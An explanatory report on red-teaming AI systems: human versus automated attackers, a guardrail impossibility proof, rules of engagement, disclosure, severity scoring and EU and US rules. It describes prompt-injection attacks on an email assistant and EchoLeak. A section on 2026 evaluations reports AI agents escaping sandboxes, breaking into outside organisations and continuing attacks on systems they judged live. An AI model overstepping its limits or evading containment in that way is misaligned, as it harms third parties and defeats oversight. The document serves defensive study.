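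These figures don't show how often an attack on a finished product would work. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards around the Gemini models, and a model may resist a harmful instruction more firmly than a harmless one. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, a version of their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using 25 queries per scenario.

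### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues also compared programs with people as attackers, through an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%.

That comparison is between a crowd and a single run of one program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The comparison shows that a program can miss weaknesses that people find, but a company hiring one tester shouldn't expect the crowd's result.

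In their review, Srivastava and colleagues describe manual testing as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and automated testing as faster, cheaper and easier to repeat. They favour combining the two, with people directing the work. The table adds what the experiments above suggest, and separates programs that replay a list of attacks from those that invent them.

| | Human testers | Programs with a fixed list | AI attackers |
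|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Unfamiliar routes, but few systems at a time | Many known attacks on every new version | Many new attacks across many scenarios |
| Cost | Skilled labour for each exercise | Low once someone has built the test | Computing for every search, plus human checks |
| Blind spots | Attacks that testers overlook or find tedious | Anything missing from the list | Attacks beyond the attacking model's ability |

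A list of tests can miss whole languages. Srivastava and colleagues cite a Chinese benchmark that exposed weaknesses English tests had missed. AI attackers have a further problem, because they optimise whatever the score rewards. One program that Nasr and colleagues built learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

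Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of attacks from the Gray Swan arena, and Kurakin and colleagues therefore write that human red-teaming is close to saturation. But those were old attacks retried on new models, so the result shows that a fixed set of human attacks becomes less effective over time, as any fixed set does. It doesn't show that programs have overtaken people, because it provides little evidence of what the same people could do with a week and access to the new model.

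### What NIST proved

In June, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, who says in the announcement that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". His underlying paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in May 2026.

The paper treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of that statement. It first assumes an ideal AI system with unlimited computing power that takes prompts of any length. Under this assumption, the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

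1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
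3. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is 1,000,000, the number takes 20 bits. If the rest of the code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long.
4. The program has now output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program shorter than 1,000,000 bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

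Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which goes further than the theorem does. The unverifiable statement concerns the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. For example, a filter that accepts only ten approved questions would block every other prompt, however complicated. The conclusion is much more plausible for an assistant that has to accept open-ended language, because a finite set of rules must then judge an endless variety of ambiguous phrasings. But that argument is about language and does not depend on Gödel.

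Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which limit the length of a prompt. In principle, someone could check a finite set of prompts one by one, but he points out that Earth does not have the resources. Neither theorem shows how common successful prompts are, how to find them or how many resources the search would take.

NIST concludes from this result that red teams should keep searching for new adversarial prompts, developers should keep updating the guardrails against what they find, and owners should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. It reasons that if no fixed set of guardrails can be final, a single round of testing and repair can't be either. The aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

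The policy is sensible, though the experiments support it better than the theorem does. An update that blocks only the reported prompt does little to stop an attacker if endless variations remain. Vassilev claims only that updating the policy with newly found prompts "may be effective".

### Do imperfect defences raise attackers' costs?

A defender can accept these results and still argue that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, but their data give some indication. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. In the human contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of that model from 11.1% to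 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

The differences between models are larger. At the rates that Dziemian and colleagues report, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. The extra attempts may still add little cost. If each attempt cost one cent, the cost of a success would rise from 12 cents to $2, which wouldn't deter anyone who wanted a valuable contract. The contests also paid little per successful attack, an average of about $3 in the 2025 competition and $5 in the follow-up, although many participants presumably had other reasons to take part.

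An attacker can also spread the effort of finding an attack over many victims. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. That effort may fall as attacking models improve, since the stronger attacker in Google DeepMind's test broke more scenarios with the same number of attempts.

Attempts are much riskier for an attacker if somebody notices them. Two hundred strange emails to a finance director should raise an alarm, and a vendor can close the account of a customer who seems to be practising attacks. A defence that forces an attacker to make many visible attempts could therefore be valuable even if it would eventually fail. Contests that allow unlimited attempts without penalty don't measure this benefit.

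A controlled trial could measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. The vendor would randomly assign testers of similar skill to the email assistant with or without the defence, and give those facing the defence a full description of it. For each tester, it would record the hours, computing costs and alarms before the first leaked contract. The results would have to include testers who never succeeded. Leaving them out, as the medians above leave out failed searches, would understate how hard a strong defence is to attack. Repeating the trial after each update would show whether attacks kept getting harder or became easier again once attackers had adjusted. Outside the laboratory, a rising price for working exploits would be better evidence than another success rate. So would fewer breaches at companies that adopted the defence than at similar companies that did not.

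## What do testers and owners owe each other?

A trial like that requires the vendor to let people attack its product and the testers to do things that would be crimes without permission. Security testers address both risks in the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what they may do, to what, when, and with what legal protection. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI testing to adopt security testing's procedures, complain that AI red teams often work without such an agreement, and they list duties for each side.

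| | The owner | The testers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets the scope, the attackers to imitate and the evidence it will need for repairs | Advise on the rules from experience, then follow them and put the owner's goals first |
| Legal protection | Grants reasonable protection for good-faith testing, for example through bug bounties (payments for reported flaws) | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
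| Disclosure | Sets a disclosure policy and permits publication after a grace period | Report flaws according to that policy |
| Other affected parties | Settles who will contact them, and tells the testers how it is going | Contact them if that is the testers' job, and otherwise consider asking about progress |

The table has no row for repair, but elsewhere in the paper Sinha and colleagues make testers responsible for demonstrating a flaw and arguing fairly for how serious it is, and the owner responsible for working with them to fix it.

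### Rules for testing the email assistant

The scope should name systems, not just a product. For the email assistant, it could include the assistant, the code that fetches mail, and 20 test mailboxes, and exclude everything else. This matters because the service key opens every mailbox in the company. A tester with the key could prove the problem by opening two test mailboxes, without opening the finance director's.

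The rules might forbid writing to real customers, deleting mail and keeping any passwords the testers find. They should also limit the number of attempts, since an automated attacker that makes 800 tries per scenario can run up a large bill or slow the service for other users.

Data handling is easier if the testers never need real data. The company can fill the test mailboxes with invented contracts, each containing a unique string of characters, and the testers can try to make the assistant send them to an address the testers control. If a string arrives there, it proves the leak without exposing real data. If a real contract turns up, the testers record that it happened but do not copy the text. The agreement also needs a date for deleting the logs, which may contain attack emails that still work against the assistant.

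Testers must pause when a stop condition is met, such as a test email reaching someone outside the exercise, a noticeable slowdown, or signs that a real intruder is already in the system. Each side names a person who can halt the test at any hour. If the assistant has a memory, the testers should also keep a list of everything they plant and remove those items at the end, because a false note planted during the test could affect an employee weeks later.

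Every restriction makes the test less realistic. If the rules forbid deceiving staff, the test doesn't cover an attacker who starts by phoning the help desk, and the testers should say so in the final report.

### Permission and protection

An owner can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The company may rent the assistant from a vendor, which may pay another firm for the model and a third for servers. The testers then need permission from each firm whose systems they will attack.

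A well-known dispute over permission in conventional security began in 2019, when sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire inside a courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired Coalfire to test the building, but nobody had told the county, which owned it. The testers had a contract and a letter of authorisation, but they spent a night in jail because the judicial branch and the county disagreed about who could give permission. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

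Testers who work on harmful content face a different risk. Someone who spends weeks getting a chatbot to produce descriptions of child abuse or suicide has to read them, and Sinha and colleagues compare the effects to those of content moderation. They advise teams to limit exposure and offer recovery services. An owner could let testers decline a topic without giving a reason, rotate the worst work among them, and have software blur images until a tester needs to see them. These measures take time, so they belong in the budget as well as the rules.

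### Agents that left their test environments

Some tests now use AI agents as the attackers, so the rules have to restrain software as well as people. Developers also run such tests on their own models to learn how well the models can hack, normally in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. In 2026, several of these tests reached real organisations.

OpenAI's case was the first to become public. According to the company's technical report, in July its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI says the actions were an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach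 Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the breach the week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had caused it.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. Its report concludes that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. There had also been warnings in May, when agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July, when they caused an outage in internal software. A stop condition that halted testing after unexplained behaviour might have prevented the breach, though the significance of such behaviour is much easier to see afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation. Testers can address this by giving an agent an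 acceptable way to report that it cannot finish.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left them with internet access, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic took full responsibility and said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen or exposed sensitive information.

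This was largely a failure of the agreement between the two parties. Before a test starts, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, with both sides watching to confirm that the attempt fails. The check takes minutes and does not depend on either side's description of the set-up.

The models' behaviour also shows why a written instruction is a weak form of containment. CyberScoop reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified its targets as live systems and kept attacking them. Claude Mythos 5 produced evidence that it was on the open internet, then took a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation. An internal test model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. That last result is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show that newer models can be trusted to stop.

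Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) and missed a fourth incident. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, that the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant records had overlooked some of them. Staff came across the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They included the fourth incident, a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

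Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful check on the method, but Anthropic already knew about them, and one Claude model might overlook the same kinds of evidence as another.

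None of the victims had agreed to rules of engagement, so Anthropic owed them at least a prompt explanation. Accounts differ on how promptly they got one. Xinhua reports that Anthropic notified them promptly and that two of the three had been unaware of the intrusions. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that one organisation had not yet heard from the company when the disclosure appeared. By September, Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

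The problem extends beyond these two companies. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Google and Meta among those that have reported escapes, and says many researchers at the AI companies think there may have been hundreds or thousands more over the summer. That range is a guess, but it suggests that few people inside the companies trust their monitoring to have caught every escape.

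### Ten practices for containing agents

The US government responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It sorts ten practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | How the stage applies to the 2026 incidents |
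|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Trained staff and an organisation ready to respond | Anthropic's tests had an internet connection that nobody intended |
| Detect | 3. Watching for unexpected activity. 4. Checking and securing the monitors | An intrusion in January went unnoticed until August |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Anthropic could search for earlier incidents because it had kept its transcripts |
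| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Anthropic suspended cyber evaluations that could reach the public internet |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Sharing information publicly | Hugging Face reported its breach before OpenAI said its models were responsible |

The first practice has the most direct advice for testers. An agent should have only the access its task requires and should reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and ways to stop an agent quickly. They tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They also want agents to be given their own rules of engagement, which is sensible as long as the rules are not the only barrier.

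Developers should use both people and AI systems to red-team these containment controls before relying on them. The AI systems should take part only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

For the second practice, organisations should agree in advance how to rate an incident, run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has reached their systems. The channel matters because a victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did. Johnson adds that, under the guidance, executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks, and companies should work with independent auditors.

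The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because tests produce too much data for people to read. A realistic approach might be to use ordinary software to block connections, which does not require judgement, and AI to select records for people to examine.

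NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, from a cybersecurity incident, in which someone or something compromises a system or its data. If a stranger's planted email makes the email assistant forward a contract, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agencies count an attacker's instruction as an instruction. If the assistant sends a contract to a supplier unprompted, to finish a task faster, that may be both. An unauthorised payment made for the same reason, also unprompted, can be a control incident even if no data leaks.

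Definitions of a control incident are not yet consistent. NSA's (2026) press release describes one as having real-world impacts, while the guidance includes uninstructed actions that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that followed the press release would keep fewer records of harmless escapes, which are often the least damaging warnings available. The guidance puts near-misses, such as an open connection that no agent used, in a separate category.

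It is too early to know whether the practices work, though they come partly from established security advice and several address failures that have happened. Responsibilities are less settled, and NIST lists clarifying them for developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates two duties that companies could easily treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent future failures. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority, which a company can file without telling its competitors anything they could use.

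### Disclosing a flaw

Most tests find a flaw rather than end in an escape. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and they agree on a date for making the details public. The delay gives the vendor time to repair the product before attackers read about the flaw, and the planned publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry. EchoLeak was disclosed this way.

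Security engineers then use two public catalogues to help other defenders find out whether the flaw affects them. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as server-side request forgery and the failure to separate untrusted text from a language model's instructions. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists particular flaws in particular products, such as EchoLeak. A vendor can close a CVE entry by fixing its product, but the CWE entry stays open as long as programmers can make the same mistake.

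Sinha and colleagues follow these catalogues when they advise separating classes of AI weakness from single vulnerabilities. A report that "the model is vulnerable to prompt injection" names only a class of weakness, which nearly every product has, and gives the vendor nothing to fix. The vendor can fix a single vulnerability, such as a certain kind of email making one version of an assistant send a contract outside the company.

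### Flaws that vendors can reduce but not remove

A programmer can fix a missing password check by adding it, but a flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to fix because it comes from billions of weights that also produce everything else the model does. Retraining on a successful attack makes that attack and similar ones less likely to work, but the model will still receive wordings that nobody trained it on, and the new weights may make it refuse ordinary requests. The vendor can add filters and remove permissions, which reduces the damage without repairing the model.

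Models that anyone can download are even harder to secure. Sinha and colleagues point out that the developer must defend against attackers with full access to the weights, and that the developer cannot repair copies after release. A corrected version helps only the users who install it.

This weakens the usual bargain behind disclosure. A 90-day delay makes sense if a fix will be ready by then. If no complete fix is coming, publishing at any time will inform attackers while the flaw still exists, and staying silent will leave customers unaware of a risk they could have reduced. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and coordination among more parties. Publishing in parts would also help. The finder could tell customers early which permissions to remove, and keep the working prompts private until vendors have done what they can.

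Milad Nasr and his colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT output text it had memorised from its training data. They disclosed the vulnerability to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

The two catalogues help explain what happened. The class of weakness is that language models memorise some of their training text and can be made to repeat it. OpenAI fixed one instance in its own product, but that did not protect a model that another company was training. Telling Google might not have been enough either, because someone there would also have had to turn the report into a test that every new model must pass before release.

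### Scoring severity

An owner with 30 findings has to decide which to fix first. Most security teams start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker needs a login or a victim's help, with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score also rises if the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

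EchoLeak's two ratings came from different answers to those questions.

| | National Vulnerability Database | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of exploitation | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | None | Low |
| Damage spreads beyond the component | No | Yes |
| Impact | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Score | 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5 | 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3 |

The raters agreed on how easy the attack was and on the main harm. They differed slightly on integrity and disagreed about where Copilot ends, which is hard to decide for an assistant that reads from half a dozen other programs. Changing only the answer about Copilot's boundary would have raised the lower score to about 8.6, which is still "high", so both differences were needed to make the flaw "critical".

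A more basic problem is that CVSS can give harmful content a score of zero, however dangerous the content is. The formula does this whenever there is no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which may be the case when a chatbot explains how to make a poison. Version 4.0 added an optional rating for danger to people, but it does not change the score. CVSS also barely accounts for chance. It rates an attack's complexity only as low or high, so a planted email that works once in 50 attempts may get the same score as one that always works.

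OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is meant to account for what an agent can do. Version 0.5, a 2025 draft, rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The final score is the average of the ratings' total and the CVSS score, reduced slightly if no one is known to have exploited the flaw.

Suppose the planted-email leak has a CVSS score of 7.5 and the email assistant's features add up to 8. Before the last adjustment, the new score is (7.5 + 8) ÷ 2, or 7.75. If the vendor removes the assistant's memory and its ability to act alone, the feature total might fall to 6 and the new score to 6.75. The vendor gets a lower score for making the agent less powerful, which is what a defender would want.

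But the averaging can lower a serious flaw's score. A flaw that scores 9.3 under CVSS would drop to 7.65 in an agent whose features add up to 6, although nothing about the agent makes the flaw less serious. The new score also doesn't measure the attack's success rate or the harm to third parties. An owner would do better to report the CVSS score, the success rate with the number of attempts, and a plain description of the worst outcome side by side, because a single number doesn't show which of them determined the decision.

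### Checking the repair

The testers' last duty is to find out whether the fix worked. One attempt is enough for the missing password check, but a flaw that appears only sometimes can easily pass a retest by luck. Suppose a planted email made the system leak a contract in 2% of attempts before the fix. If the fix did nothing, 50 independent attempts would still produce no leaks 36% of the time (0.98^50). Bringing that chance below 5% would take 149 attempts.

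Resending the original attack email won't reveal whether the filter blocks only that exact wording. The testers should therefore write new versions after the repair, based on how the repair works, and withhold some from the vendor's engineers. They also need to rerun the assistant's ordinary tasks, since a fix that makes it refuse to summarise invoices will soon be switched off.

The owner may not want to pay for a retest once the report is finished. The testers and owner can therefore use the rules of engagement to set aside days for it at the start and to name the people who must fix each kind of finding. Otherwise, the engineers may mark a flaw as fixed after the testers leave, without anyone checking the fix.

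### People who test without being asked

All these duties assume a contract, but many flaws are found by people whom no owner hired. A customer might notice that the email assistant reveals other customers' messages. If she investigates, she may breach the terms of service, lose her account or receive a letter from a lawyer. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often do not protect good-faith research.

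*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would submit standardised reports and follow published rules of engagement. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, beyond conventional security, and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows the rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose products it might affect. The centre would address the problem in the training-data case, where a report to one developer did not protect another's users.

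The protection should be conditional, so that an attacker who gets caught can't gain it just by claiming to be a researcher. It should cover someone who stops at the first private letter and reports the flaw, but not someone who copies thousands of letters or demands payment for silence, since either would break any reasonable rules. In borderline cases, the researcher has to trust the company to judge fairly, which is a weak position if the flaw embarrasses the company.

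A company's promise also binds only that company. Another firm whose servers the researcher accessed could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but it may be unclear whether testing a recruitment chatbot for racial bias counts as security research.

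Some companies have since acted. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. In March, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as conventional security flaws. Reports involving planted instructions qualify only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. That threshold reduces the number of chance results the company has to review, but it would exclude an email that makes a system leak a contract in 2% of attempts, even though an attacker who can send a few hundred such emails would probably succeed at least once.

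## What do standards and laws require?

OpenAI set that threshold of half the attempts itself, and another company could set it at one in ten or offer no bounty at all. Laws and standards limit this choice to different degrees. A law binds the companies it covers, and a regulator can punish a breach. A formal standard is a technical document that a recognised body has approved through a fixed procedure, and companies can ignore it unless a law or contract refers to it. Guidance and public commitments rely on companies' goodwill and fear of embarrassment.

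The main binding law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies its rules for general-purpose models. ISO and IEC, which jointly write international technical standards, and the European standards body ETSI have published or started several documents on testing and securing AI. In the US, NIST publishes a voluntary risk framework, and six companies have made promises under a White House accord.

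| Document | Issuer | Status | Date | Who it covers | Testing it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | European Union | Binding law, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "Appropriate" robustness and cybersecurity, with no test named |
| AI Act, Article 55 | European Union | Binding law, in application | 2 August 2025 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Documented adversarial testing |
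| Code of Practice | European Commission | Voluntary way to show compliance | July 2025 | Companies that sign it | Model evaluations, usually with outside evaluators |
| TS 42119-2 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary, published | November 2025 | Anyone testing an AI system | Tests chosen by risk, with standard records |
| TS 42119-7 | ISO and IEC | In development | Registered April 2025 | Anyone red-teaming an AI system | Guidance on planning, running and reporting an exercise |
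| 27090 | ISO and IEC | Draft in 2025 | | Organisations that build or use AI | Guidance on detecting and reducing security threats |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Voluntary, published | Winter 2025–26 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Security tests before release and before deployment |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Voluntary guidance | January 2023, draft successor December 2026 | Any organisation | Evaluation and records of security and resilience |
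| White House accord | US government | Voluntary commitments | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

### High-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to give high-risk systems an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it for as long as the systems are in use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The article covers two groups of high-risk systems: those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and those in Annex I products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

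The European Commission's *Article 15* treats accidents and attacks separately. The fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the fifth covers outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what a system does. Under the fifth, the provider must take measures "where appropriate" to deal with poisoned training data, poisoned components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Most of that list comes from adversarial machine learning. The law's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers the underlying IT infrastructure, so a provider that tests only its model has probably not done enough.

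The word "robustness" can mislead engineers. Machine learning researchers use it for resistance to both accidents and attacks, as Nolte and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, but Article 15 puts attacks under cybersecurity. A high score on RobustBench would therefore be evidence about the cybersecurity requirement in paragraph 5, and a provider would still need other tests for the robustness requirement in paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and want lawyers and researchers to agree on terms that both can use.

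Providers have longer to prepare than first planned. Under the European Commission's original timetable, the remaining rules would have applied in August 2026 and August 2027, but consultations during 2025 found problems with implementing them, and the Commission proposed amendments. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists application dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, so a recruitment system on sale today does not yet have to meet the article.

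The email assistant will probably never fall under the high-risk rules, because summarising mail is not a listed high-risk use. Its vendor still has duties under EU data protection law, which requires organisations that handle personal data, such as the contents of a mailbox, to test their security measures regularly. That law was not written for language models and does not mention planted instructions.

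### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to affect public health, safety, security or society across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers have had four duties since 2 August 2025:

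- to evaluate the model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "adequate" cybersecurity.

Article 55 is the law's clearest requirement for something like red-teaming, but it concerns the model, so a provider could test thoroughly without examining the kind of ordinary software that EchoLeak also exploited. If a smaller company builds an email assistant on another company's model, the model's provider must attack the model under Article 55, but Article 15 does not require the smaller company to attack the assistant.

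The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting the article's brief requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter describe how they will evaluate their models, decide in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

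The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

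The first formal cases may concern the tests in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

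The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and an unreleased research model did much of the hacking in OpenAI's case. But Article 55 tells providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, which would mean little if every duty began at release. The exemption is also a poor defence for any model already on the market when it was tested. Until a court rules, developers would be unwise to assume that the Act doesn't cover their tests.

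### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU gives some standards a special legal effect. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard to support a law, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

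The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI. In February 2026, the Commission wrote that their joint committee on AI, set up in June 2021, was still developing the standards and that the Official Journal had cited none. Companies can use ISO/IEC and ETSI documents in the meantime, but following one does not by itself give a company the presumption of conformity.

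ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, applies an existing series on software testing to AI. Testers identify a system's risks, then choose tests to match. They test single components, the connections between them, and the whole system. The document adds types of test that ordinary software does not need, including checks on the quality of training data and on the model itself, and explains how to record the tests using the older series' templates. None of these steps requires testers to imitate an attacker. The approach is consistent with CISA's view of AI red-teaming as one branch of software testing.

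The part devoted to red-teaming is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. It is meant to cover terminology, how to plan and carry out an exercise, how to report findings, and where red-teaming fits in a system's life cycle, for every type of AI system. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and it was still at that first stage in March 2026, although the introduction to Part 2 describes it in the present tense, as if it were already published. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, also from ISO/IEC, covers systems that generate text from prompts, so it would be the most useful standard for chatbot testers. It also uses red-teaming and builds on Part 7, and both parts are unfinished.

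Two security documents complement this series. ISO/IEC 27090, a draft in 2025, gives guidance on threats specific to AI systems and how to detect and reduce them. ETSI EN 304 223 sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement. An organisation that claims to follow it must test models and systems before releasing them and, if it operates a system, must test that system before putting it to use. The standard also recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI. Its requirements suit the email assistant better than the AI Act does because they do not depend on a list of high-risk uses.

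### Guidance and promises in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions. For the email assistant, *govern* would mean naming somebody who can delay a launch. *Map* would mean listing what the assistant can reach and who might attack it. *Measure* would mean testing the assistant, including for security and resilience, and recording the results. *Manage* would mean deciding which findings to fix first. The framework does not say how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

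NIST (2026) released a draft successor, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on 9 December and asked for comments. The draft keeps the four functions. NIST also intends its new taxonomy of attacks to inform future standards. The ten practices for containing agents cite controls from NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that already uses that framework can add the practices to it.

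The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) is also voluntary, but it is more specific about who must act. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

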